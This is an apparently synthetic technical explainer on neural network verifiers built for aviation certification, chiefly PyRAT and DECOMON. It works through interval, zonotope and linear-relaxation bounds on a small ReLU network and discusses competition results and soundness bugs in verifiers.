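# Neural network verifiers built for certification: PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple

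## What a neural network verifier does and why certification asks more of it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a trained neural network over a whole region of inputs. A test checks the network's output for a single input, while a verifier calculates with the whole region, so its proof covers every point in it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying networks for aircraft collision avoidance, describes Reluplex as the first logic-based solver of its kind designed for deep networks. Researchers used Reluplex to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

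Most verifiers since then have come out of universities. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools, six of them built by university teams. The seventh was PyRAT, from the French public research body CEA. PyRAT is also one of three verifiers whose makers are aiming at certification, along with DECOMON, from the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, and Saimple, from the French software company Numalis.

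### Networks, properties and verdicts

A trained network is a fixed function N that takes n numbers and returns m numbers. It alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add constants, and nonlinear activation functions. The most common activation function is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. It holds exactly when every input in X yields an output in Y, written N(X) ⊆ Y, where N(X) is the set of all outputs the network produces from X. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, whose networks take five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and return a score for each possible piece of advice. X contains the encounters in which the intruder is at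 least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the other aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Y contains the outputs in which the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

That property is easy to write down because each input is a physical quantity. Images are harder, since nobody can define the set of all pixel grids that show a pedestrian. The usual approach is to start from one image and consider the images close to it. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, for a margin ε, if it assigns the same class to every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀. If the network returns a quantity instead of a class, the output has to stay within a chosen tolerance. Some authors prefer the name local stability, which is arguably more accurate, because a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post still meets this definition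 if it makes the same mistake for every nearby image. A stricter version compares the output with the true label.

Computing N(X) exactly takes a lot of computation. For networks with only ReLU activations the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long running times in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all the reachable outputs and possibly others. If this larger set lies inside Y, so does N(X), and the verdict is true. If only part of it lies outside Y, the check is inconclusive, because that part may consist entirely of outputs that no input in X produces. For a verdict of false, the verifier needs either a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y) or an over-approximation that lies wholly outside Y. When it has neither a proof nor a refutation, the verdict is unknown. PyRAT has a fourth verdict,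 timeout, for analyses that run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers true or false and never unknown. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey that classifies solvers by these traits, applies soundness only to the verdict that a property holds; whether a reported violation is real falls under completeness. A sound tool can therefore report violations that don't exist, or answer unknown to every query, so soundness alone doesn't make a tool useful.

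Completeness increases running time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no existing tool was both complete and able to scale. A claim of soundness is always relative to a particular arithmetic, and the rounded numbers in a computer differ from the real numbers in the mathematical definition. The example that follows uses real numbers.

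### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, which ranges over [−1, 1], and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

For positive x the second unit is zero and y = x. For negative x the first unit is zero and y = −x. So the network computes the absolute value of x, and its true output range is [0, 1]. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5, which holds over this range.

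The simplest verification method replaces each number with an interval and needs three rules. Negation turns [a, b] into [−b, −a]. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. ReLU is an increasing function, so it maps [a, b] to [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. The first column of results below comes from applying these rules to the whole input range, and the other two come from applying them to each half.

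| Quantity | x in [−1, 1] | x in [−1, 0] | x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| h₁ = ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] |
| h₂ = ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

On the whole range, the intervals give y in [0, 2]. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the verdict is unknown. No input actually produces an output of 2, because that would require both h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₂ = 1, which happens only at x = −1. The intervals do not record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. Lemesle and colleagues show the same weakness in a shorter calculation, where interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2] for x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. Zonotopes, the sets that PyRAT mainly uses, retain some of these dependencies.

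The other remedy is to split the input range at 0. On each half, one of the two units is always zero, the intervals give y in [0, 1], and the property holds. Since the halves together cover [−1, 1], the verdict for the whole range is true. A single cut at another point s leaves an upper bound of 1 + |s|, so a cut at 0.6 gives 1.6 and the verdict stays unknown until the verifier cuts again. Repeated splitting is the core of branch and bound. It takes very little computation with one input, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input once produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 2 to the power 3,072 for the 3,072 inputs of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

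A false property needs none of this. To refute y ≤ 0.9, it is enough to run the network at x = 1.

### What testing misses, and what verifiers get wrong

Testing is very good at that last job but cannot do the first. Suppose somebody adds three more hidden units to the small network, with large weights, so that y rises above 1.5 inside an interval of width 0.0002 and behaves as before everywhere else. A random test point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in that interval, so about nine times out of ten, a thousand random tests will all miss it and the tester will see only correct outputs. Testing becomes harder with more inputs. A grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points and still leaves gaps between them.

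Adversarial attacks improve on random testing because they use the network's gradients to search for an input that gives a wrong output, but they can still miss errors that exist. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and right answers all around them. They then attacked each network with two strong methods, one of which used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept the 206 planted errors that both methods missed. The networks had between 10 and 75 inputs, which is tiny by current standards. In the two networks where the team measured it, the planted errors lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly. Because these networks were deliberately trained to contain errors, the experiment does not indicate how often ordinary training produces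 similar ones.

The experiment was also designed to catch errors in the verifiers. Every one of the 206 instances has a known counterexample, so any verdict of true is wrong. α,β-CROWN, the highest-ranked tool in the 2025 competition, gave such verdicts, as did NeuralSAT, which came second, and the 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou. On one network with nine planted errors, α,β-CROWN in one of its two modes declared all nine instances proved. This happened because of a bug in how it handled average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with its mean. The code that computed the bounds assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, but in these networks they did, so the verifier was in effect proving properties of a different network. NeuralSAT made the same mistake because it used the same library, which the developers have since fixed.

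Two leading tools agreed on a wrong answer, which is awkward because agreement between tools is the usual check. Kaulen and colleagues note that the right answer to a competition problem is generally unknown in advance, so the organisers rely on one tool to find a counterexample where another has claimed a proof. The 2025 competition did include 100 problems with known answers, because verifiers, like other software, "may contain bugs". Tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Three of the seven tools had results marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample under the strict rule for accepting counterexamples, and five did under a rule that allowed for small rounding differences.

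PyRAT did well on this count, with no such results under the strict rule and two under the looser one. Zhou and colleagues also found no false proofs from it, but on only 186 instances, because the version they tested did not support the remaining networks. PyRAT also proved less than other tools, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong. On ordinary instances of the simplest convolutional design, it proved 25 percent, against 45 to 47.5 percent for the best modes of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

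A verifier loses points for a false proof in a competition. In an aircraft programme, a false proof does more harm than a missed test, because people know that other inputs remain untested after the tests pass, whereas a proof gives them a reason to stop looking. If the engineers drop tests or reviews because of the proof, a faulty network passes with no further check to catch the fault.

### What certification adds

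Aviation has already faced this problem with ordinary software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) recounts how DO-178C, the international standard for avionics software, and its supplement DO-333 made it possible in the 2010s to certify software by mathematical proof, with an emphasis on sound methods. The review concludes from the methods that industry then chose that the desirable traits are automation and soundness, including soundness with respect to floating-point computation, and it does not list speed, on which research tools compete.

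Tool qualification is the process by which an authority accepts a tool's output in place of work that people would otherwise do or check by other means. When the tool is a neural network verifier, the authority examines the verifier rather than the network. It asks who wrote the program, what the program claims to prove, for which arithmetic the claim holds, and what evidence there is that the code proves it.

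EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in a machine-learned component. Verifying the trained network is only one part of that work. EASA also managed MLEAP, a two-year research project to identify concrete ways of complying with learning assurance.

ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint standard for developing and assuring aeronautical products that use machine learning. EUROCAE in Europe calls it ED-324, and SAE International in the United States calls it ARP6983. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the joint committee was formed in 2019 and includes members from industry, authorities and universities. It was still drafting the standard in August 2025.

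### Three makers with different reasons

"Built for certification" describes an aim that the three makers share, not a status that an authority has granted. Later sections cover the evidence on how close each tool comes to that aim. The makers arrived at it in different ways.

CEA-List, the CEA institute that develops PyRAT, already had experience analysing ordinary programs, above all with Frama-C, its analysis software for the C language. According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, PyRAT grew out of a request from the energy engineering company Technip Energies, and CEA-List adapted the principle behind Frama-C "to Python". The phrase is loose, since PyRAT is written in Python but analyses neural networks rather than Python programs. The shared principle is abstract interpretation, which computes with simple sets that are certain to contain every value a program can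 produce. Development began in 2019. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* attributes the project to a pressing need for software certification and lists Airbus, Renault and Technip Energies among the users. The tool is closed-source, though CEA can license it free of charge for research and teaching.

Airbus must convince authorities that its aircraft are safe. Its paper *Decomon* describes a library that computes upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs as its inputs vary, for networks built with Keras, a widely used programming library. Decomon is intended for engineers who already work with Keras and would rather not deal with the technicalities of verification. The developers hope that making the method available to these engineers will promote the formal certification of neural networks in safety-critical systems.

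Numalis sells validation software. Arnault Ioualalen founded the company in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his former doctoral supervisor, and it first worked on the numerical accuracy of critical avionics code. Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests*, a history of the company, recalls two failures of computer arithmetic: the Patriot missile that went off course in 1991 because of a small clock error, and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, when a number was too large for its format. Numalis later moved on to neural networks with support from the French defence ministry. In one of its presentations, the company says it regards "probably" safe as unacceptable in critical applications.

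Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* describes the resulting product as available as an online service or for installation on a customer's own machines, and links it to ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on the robustness of AI systems. Numalis describes itself as a major contributor to that series. It also carried out MLEAP for EASA in a consortium with Airbus Protect and the French metrology laboratory LNE. Firms with their own verifiers have thus helped to work out how an authority might judge such tools. This is common in technical standardisation, where vendors have the expertise, but it is a reason to look for evidence from outside the companies.

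## How PyRAT proves a property

PyRAT takes a trained network and a property and returns a verdict. It simplifies the network, looks for a counterexample and carries a set of inputs through the layers. If the resulting bounds are too loose to decide the property, it splits the problem into smaller pieces and analyses each one. Most of this can be worked through by hand on the small network from the previous section, which computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1]. Plain intervals gave y in [0, 2], so the verdict was unknown.

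### Reading the network and the property

PyRAT mainly reads networks in ONNX, an exchange format that stores a network as a graph of operations. Lemesle and colleagues also list Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch models, with more limited support. PyRAT converts each network into its own internal representation.

The standard format for properties is VNN-LIB, the language of the annual verification competition. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample instead of the property itself. For the small network it needs two lines:

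```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

X0 is the input and Y0 the output, so the file defines a counterexample as an input between −1 and 1 that produces an output of 1.5 or more. If there is no such input, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how local robustness fits this form. The file lists all the other classes as alternatives, and an input is a counterexample if the network predicts any of them.

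The inversion makes mistakes easy, because an engineer who writes down the outputs they want ends up checking a different property. PyRAT's own format, written as a text file or through Python, avoids this problem. The user gives an interval for each input and then the condition that the outputs must meet.

PyRAT next simplifies the network. It removes redundant transpose layers, which only rearrange an array, and merges each matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it. It also removes a softmax layer if the property doesn't need it. Softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so removing it from the end of a network doesn't change which class scores highest. Lemesle and colleagues describe these steps as conservative, meaning that they don't change the network's result in any way that affects the property. PyRAT then analyses the rewritten network, so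 a proof about the original depends on every rewrite being correct.

### Looking for a counterexample first

Before computing with any sets, PyRAT looks for a counterexample by running the original model on random inputs and on inputs from adversarial attacks. If it finds one, the analysis ends. The property y ≤ 0.9 would probably fail at this stage, because one random input in ten violates it.

The set calculation that follows can also refute a property if the whole output set for some box of inputs lies outside Y. PyRAT then returns an input from that box as the counterexample. Users can adjust the counterexample search or switch it off.

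Anyone who has the network can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A proof is harder to check from outside, so for now, trusting a proof mostly means trusting the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues give as a longer-term goal that competing tools should have to accompany their positive verdicts with proofs that a separate program could inspect.

### Carrying a set through the layers

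If the search finds nothing, PyRAT turns to abstract interpretation. The starting set contains every input in X. Each layer has a rule that turns one set into another, and the rule is safe if the new set contains everything the layer can produce from the old one. If every rule is safe, the final set is an over-approximation of N(X), and PyRAT compares it with Y. The textbook theory requires more mathematical structure than zonotopes have, but Lemesle and colleagues note that safe rules are enough. This makes the tool easier to assess, because assessors can examine the rules one layer type at a time.

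A zonotope describes each of its coordinates as a centre plus weighted noise symbols:

xᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁ε₁ + αᵢ₂ε₂ + … + αᵢₘεₘ, with every εⱼ in [−1, 1].

The centre βᵢ and the weights αᵢⱼ are fixed numbers. All coordinates use the same noise symbols, which lets a zonotope represent dependencies between them. Coordinate i is smallest when every term is as negative as possible and largest when every term is as positive as possible, so it lies between βᵢ − Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ| and βᵢ + Σⱼ|αᵢⱼ|.

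PyRAT builds the first zonotope from the box in the property. An input that ranges over [l, u] becomes (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)εᵢ, where εᵢ is a noise symbol used only for that input. Linear layers need no approximation, because zonotopes can be added or multiplied by constants exactly, by applying the same operation to their centres and weights. For x in [−1, 1], the expression x − x becomes ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2].

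ReLU needs more care. If the bounds l and u of its input are both positive, the output equals the input. If both are negative, the output is zero. In either case ReLU is a straight line over the whole range, and the ReLU is called stable. When l < 0 < u the graph has a kink, and PyRAT encloses it in a sloping band:

ReLU(x) lies in ax + b/2 + (b/2)εₘ₊₁, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l).

The upper edge of the band, ax + b, is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower edge, ax, runs parallel to it through the origin. The ReLU graph lies between the two, and the new noise symbol εₘ₊₁ represents the position within the band. In the small network, both ReLUs have inputs that range over [−1, 1], so a = b = 0.5 for each.

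| Quantity | Zonotope | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x | ε₁ | [−1, 1] |
| h₁ = ReLU(x) | 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ | [−0.5, 1] |
| h₂ = ReLU(−x) | 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃ | [−0.5, 1] |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ | [0, 1] |

The two ε₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving [0, 1], the true output range. Since the upper bound is below 1.5, PyRAT proves y ≤ 1.5 without splitting anything. For h₁ and h₂ individually, however, the zonotope is looser than the plain interval because it allows negative values, down to −0.5, which a ReLU cannot output.

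The exact result also owes something to the symmetry of the range. Let x range over [−1, 3] instead, so that the true range of y is [0, 3]. The same rule now gives

y = 1.25 + ε₁ + 0.375ε₂ + 0.375ε₃,

which lies in [−0.5, 3]. Plain intervals give [0, 4]. Each method gets one end right, and together they give [0, 3]. PyRAT takes advantage of this by always running the interval calculation alongside the others by default and intersecting the bounds at layers such as ReLU. Intervals add little to the running time.

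PyRAT uses different bands for other activation functions. For the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, the band has the slope of the line between the curve's two end points and is wide enough to include the points where the curve is furthest from that line. No part of the sigmoid is straight, so every sigmoid adds a noise symbol, whereas a stable ReLU adds none.

The analysis slows down mainly because the number of symbols grows. Each operation takes time at least proportional to the number of symbols multiplied by the number of coordinates. PyRAT can cap the number of symbols by merging some of them, which gives a larger set that still contains every reachable value. The user can tune how much PyRAT merges for each network.

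### Rewriting the network to keep the dependencies

A zonotope's record of dependencies is lost if the tool reduces it to separate bounds too early. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate this with the property y₀ ≤ y₁ and the outputs

y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Taken separately, y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3]. These intervals overlap, so they are not enough to determine whether y₀ can exceed y₁. But y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so y₀ never exceeds y₁. PyRAT therefore adds a matrix multiplication at the end of the network to compute such differences and rewrites the property in terms of them. This is particularly useful for local robustness, where every check compares the scores of two classes.

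Max pooling, a common layer in image networks, gets similar treatment. It keeps the largest value in each small window, and a verifier can break it down into maxima of two numbers at a time. An older tool, DNNV, replaced each of these with

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

The last two terms together equal b, but a zonotope does not recover this once it has approximated them separately. If b ranges over [−1, 1], they are the h₁ and h₂ of the table above, and h₁ − h₂ = ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.25ε₃ lies in [−1.5, 1.5] instead of [−1, 1]. PyRAT uses the shorter identity

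max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b,

which has one ReLU where the other has three, and leaves b exact. It also makes the added convolution layers a third smaller. The identity holds for real numbers. A computer that works out (a − b) + b with rounded numbers may get something slightly different from a, so even this harmless-looking rewrite needs an argument about rounding if the proof is supposed to cover the network as it actually runs.

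### Tighter bounds from constraints

The band around a ReLU includes points below the graph, which is why h₁ could appear to fall to −0.5. A constrained zonotope removes them. It has the same centre and weights, but the noise symbols must also satisfy a list of inequalities, each of the form

Aₖ₁ε₁ + … + Aₖₘεₘ + bₖ ≥ 0.

For every unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds two inequalities that require the output to be at least zero and at least the input. Together with the band's upper edge, these inequalities reduce the band to a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph.

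A bound can no longer be computed as a simple sum, because the smallest value of β + Σⱼαⱼεⱼ now depends on which combinations of noise symbol values the inequalities allow. Finding that value is a linear optimisation problem. Lemesle and colleagues avoid existing solvers because they struggle as networks grow and constraints accumulate, and because they are often unsound with respect to real arithmetic. A solver that stops slightly above the true minimum reports a lower bound that is too high, which can produce a false proof.

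CEA's alternative is the Lagrangian dual, which approaches the minimum from below. Choose a number λₖ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, for each inequality. For any permitted combination of noise symbols, the left-hand side of every inequality is at least zero, and it remains so after multiplication by λₖ. Subtracting all these products from the quantity of interest can therefore only make it smaller, or leave it as it is:

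β + Σⱼαⱼεⱼ ≥ β + Σⱼαⱼεⱼ − Σₖλₖ(ΣⱼAₖⱼεⱼ + bₖ).

The right-hand side is an ordinary zonotope expression. Its smallest value over all noise symbols in [−1, 1], with the inequalities now ignored, comes from the same simple sum as before:

L(λ) = β − Σₖλₖbₖ − Σⱼ|αⱼ − ΣₖλₖAₖⱼ|.

Ignoring the inequalities at this stage is safe because searching over more combinations cannot raise the minimum. So L(λ) is a valid lower bound for any nonnegative multipliers, though poor ones make it loose. To get an upper bound, PyRAT can find a lower bound on the negative of the quantity and flip its sign.

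The small network with x in [−1, 3] shows how this works. There the zonotope alone gave y ≥ −0.5. Add the single inequality h₁ ≥ 0, which in terms of noise symbols reads 1.125 + 1.5ε₁ + 0.375ε₂ ≥ 0. The formula becomes

L(λ) = 1.25 − 1.125λ − |1 − 1.5λ| − 0.375|1 − λ| − 0.375.

| Multiplier λ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | −0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 |

All four bounds hold for y, whose true minimum is 0. A multiplier of 0 removes the inequality and gives the old bound, 2/3 gives the exact minimum, and 1 is too large and gives a looser bound than using no constraint.

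Because the problem is linear and the noise symbols are bounded, the best possible L(λ) equals the true constrained minimum, a property called strong duality. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks, and it can stop at any point and use the bound it has. I think this is the design choice that best suits certification, because the bound's correctness doesn't depend on the search, which is hard to trust. An assessor only needs to check that the final formula is evaluated safely.

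### Hybrid zonotopes

Constrained zonotopes still approximate each unstable ReLU, while hybrid zonotopes represent it exactly by adding noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. Each of these symbols switches between the flat and rising parts of the ReLU. A hybrid zonotope with p such symbols is a union of up to 2^p constrained zonotopes, and it can describe any network with piecewise-linear activation functions.

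A layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary noise symbols, d switches and 3d constraints to this description, so its size grows in proportion to the network. PyRAT can reuse the description for several input regions. Computing a bound from it is harder, because the switch settings have to be chosen. This is a mixed-integer linear problem, which PyRAT passes to an external solver. Lemesle and colleagues say the method works only on small networks for now. It also needs a solver, which the dual bound does not.

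### Splitting the problem

PyRAT can apply branch and bound either to the inputs or to the ReLUs.

To split on inputs, PyRAT keeps a list of unsettled boxes. It takes a box from the list and analyses it. If it proves the property on that box, it drops the box. If it finds a counterexample, it ends the whole analysis. If the result is unknown, it cuts the box into equal parts along one input and puts the parts back on the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds everywhere. With x in [−1, 3], one cut in the middle gives [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The zonotope is exact on the left half, as the table showed, and on the right half both ReLUs are stable, so y = x. A single cut therefore gives the true range [0, 3], even though it is not at the kink at 0.

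When a network has several inputs, it matters a great deal which one PyRAT cuts. PyRAT scores each input by its width and by the weights that connect its noise symbol to the outputs, then cuts the one that seems to have the most influence on the property. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but not for networks that take images, which have far too many.

Splitting on ReLUs avoids that problem. PyRAT picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once with the ReLU's input restricted to negative values and once with it restricted to positive values. The ReLU is linear in each case, and a constrained zonotope can store the restriction as one more inequality. In the small network, restricting x to negative values makes h₁ zero and −x positive, so the other ReLU is linear too. Two cases therefore cover every input, instead of four. One ReLU often depends on thousands of pixels,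 so a single split can divide the input region along all of them at once.

PyRAT chooses which ReLU to split using the noise symbol that each ReLU introduced. The symbol's weight in the output measures how much of the final uncertainty came from approximating that ReLU, and PyRAT multiplies this weight by an estimate of what fixing the ReLU would change. The estimate is quick to compute but, as Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge, ignores the effect on later ReLUs. On larger networks, PyRAT combines ReLU splitting with GPUs, but this removes its protection against rounding error.

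### The four verdicts and the claim of completeness

PyRAT returns one of four verdicts, which are true, false, unknown and timeout. Neither unknown nor timeout settles the property, so the two are equivalent for a certification argument. More time may help with a timeout, while an unknown calls for tighter sets or for splitting.

The claim of completeness applies to ReLU networks with branch and bound and unlimited time. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so splitting on them must end. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and PyRAT's sets represent it exactly. The argument does not extend to sigmoids, because no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear. Even for ReLUs, the argument assumes exact arithmetic. A property that holds with no margin could stay undecided if rounding, or a gradient search that stops early, leaves the computed bound slightly on the wrong side.

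The PyRAT team's description of its tool for the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, includes the completeness claim. The team's 2026 description omits that claim and adds that floating-point soundness applies on CPUs. Both list the same splitting methods, so the wording seems to have changed rather than the tool.

Time limits matter more in practice. In the main track of the 2026 competition, PyRAT settled 2,679 of 3,373 instances (79 percent), and none of its answers appeared on the organisers' list of incorrect results. The limits were short, at 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, and some networks were not pure ReLU networks. An engineering team could allow days, but the number of cases can double with each split, so extra time alone may not settle the remaining instances.

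### The limits of the property language

The simplest properties in PyRAT consist of an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs. The condition can use "and", "or" and "not". PyRAT also accepts conditions that mix inputs and outputs, though Lemesle and colleagues describe these as limited in what they can express. Properties identify inputs and outputs by their position in a flattened array, so a pixel in an image is written as a number.

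Some of the limits came from VNN-LIB itself. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input array and one output array. Users could not directly state that raising an input never lowers the output, because that property compares two runs of the same network. They also could not compare a network with its compressed version. The usual workaround was to merge the networks into a single ONNX file before verification, but the verified file then differs from the files that run in the product, and an authority would ask about that difference.

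Version 2.0 allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers. A query also states the number format of each input and output, such as 32-bit floating point. Version 1.0 did not specify whether a proof concerned real or rounded numbers. Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query mathematically and have used a proof assistant to check the definitions for consistency. The meaning is still not fully defined because ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been preparing one for a safety-related subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

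PyRAT added support for version 2.0 in time for the 2026 competition. Its team says zonotopes made this possible. Two networks that receive the same input share its noise symbols, so PyRAT can subtract one output from the other, as with y₀ and y₁ above. The competition results suggest that the support works. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in the new format. PyRAT scored 478, with at most 100 points per benchmark, so it must have earned points on at least three of those four.

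### What CAISAR adds

CAISAR is an open-source platform, also from CEA, that gives users a single interface to several verifiers, including PyRAT. In *CAISAR*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2022) describe how users write properties in WhyML, the language of an established platform for verifying ordinary programs. CAISAR then passes the work to one or more tools. *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* announces support for the rival verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum, as well as for AIMOS, which tests networks but does not prove properties.

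The case for such a platform is partly that research has concentrated on local robustness, as Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) argue in *The CAISAR Platform*, and partly that the many available tools are hard to compare. A richer language lets engineers state properties closer to the way they think about the system. For example, networks usually receive rescaled inputs, so a distance of 55,947.691 feet reaches the network as a different number. CAISAR can build the rescaling into the network graph, so the engineer can write the property in feet.

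Using CAISAR means trusting more software. If it mistranslated a property, PyRAT could give a sound proof of the wrong one. On the other hand, sending the same property to several verifiers is an easy way to cross-check results, though tools that share a library can share its bugs.

### Uses outside aviation

Technip Energies used PyRAT on a network that detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms. The network's inputs are structured data with a clear meaning, so the partners could define safety properties much as for ACAS Xu. PyRAT verified these properties. The September 2025 revision of the PyRAT paper adds experiments on this network.

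In Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry, PyRAT gave local robustness guarantees for image classifiers with inputs of up to 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. CEA-List also mentions a project with Renault on the robustness of a network that inspects welds from images. These guarantees hold only near the images the teams chose. The accounts of all three projects come from CEA.

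## How DECOMON bounds a Keras network

DECOMON usually returns a lower and an upper bound for each output, which the user then compares with the property, whereas PyRAT returns a verdict.

DECOMON uses linear relaxation, which encloses the network's output between two affine functions of its input (weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant). In the slides *Introducing DECOMON*, Ducoffe (2025), one of the library's developers, equates the linear relaxation used by the CROWN algorithm with the abstract interpretation used by the DeepPoly algorithm. The method is also closely related to PyRAT's zonotopes.

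### Two lines for each ReLU

A linear layer is already affine, so only the activation functions need approximating. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The upper line is the same as the upper edge of PyRAT's band:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Below the graph there is a choice. Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays under it:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

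In the small network, with x in [−1, 1], the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5 for both units. The first unit receives x and the second receives −x, so

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

The x terms cancel in the sum, leaving y ≤ 1. The lower lines, αx and −αx, also cancel if both units use the same α, so y ≥ 0. These bounds match the true range [0, 1] and prove y ≤ 1.5 without splitting.

The choice of α matters more when x ranges over [−1, 3], where the true minimum of y is still 0. PyRAT's zonotope has to give the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Airbus' *decomon package*, the reference page for the library's main functions, lists five options for the lower line, including slopes of 0, 1 and that of the upper line. The default is called "volume-slope", which suggests the common rule of choosing whichever slope, 0 or 1, leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

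| Rule for the lower line | α for h₁ | α for h₂ | Resulting bound | Lowest value on [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope zero | 0 | 0 | y ≥ 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the upper line | 0.75 | 0.25 | y ≥ 0.5x | −0.5 |
| Smaller area | 1 | 0 | y ≥ x | −1 |

The rule that fits each ReLU most closely gives the loosest output bound here, because the two lower lines no longer cancel. The order could be different on another network. DECOMON can also tune its bounds by gradient descent, by default for 100 steps, keeping each tuned parameter α between 0 and 1. Every α in that range gives a valid line, so bad tuning makes the bound looser but never wrong, at least in real arithmetic. PyRAT's search for multipliers has the same advantage.

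### Forward through the layers

Now take a unit further into the network that computes z = Σⱼwⱼhⱼ + b, where each hⱼ already has an affine lower bound Lⱼ(x) and an affine upper bound Uⱼ(x). Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, which Ducoffe calls the golden rule. The upper bound on z therefore uses Uⱼ wherever the weight is positive and Lⱼ wherever it is negative:

z ≤ Σ(wⱼ>0) wⱼUⱼ(x) + Σ(wⱼ<0) wⱼLⱼ(x) + b.

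The lower bound swaps the two. If z then enters a ReLU, DECOMON finds l by minimising the lower affine bound over the input region, and u by maximising the upper one. For a box, this takes a single pass over the weights. The minimum occurs where each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. DECOMON then uses l and u to determine the two lines for that ReLU and moves on to the next layer.

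DECOMON has three forward modes. IBP (interval bound propagation) is the interval arithmetic of the earlier examples and carries only constants. The affine mode, which the slides call "forward", carries the functions Lⱼ and Uⱼ. The hybrid mode carries both and keeps the tighter bound at each layer. On [−1, 3], IBP gives y in [0, 4], the affine mode with the smaller-area rule gives [−1, 3], and the hybrid mode gives the true range, [0, 3].

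### Backward from the output

Forward propagation replaces a unit with its bounds before it is clear how later layers will use that unit. Suppose the small network has one more layer, which computes r = y − h₁. Since y = h₁ + h₂, r is just h₂, and its true range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. The affine forward mode has by then stored 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and, with α = 0, 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. Subtracting gives

−0.5x − 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 1,

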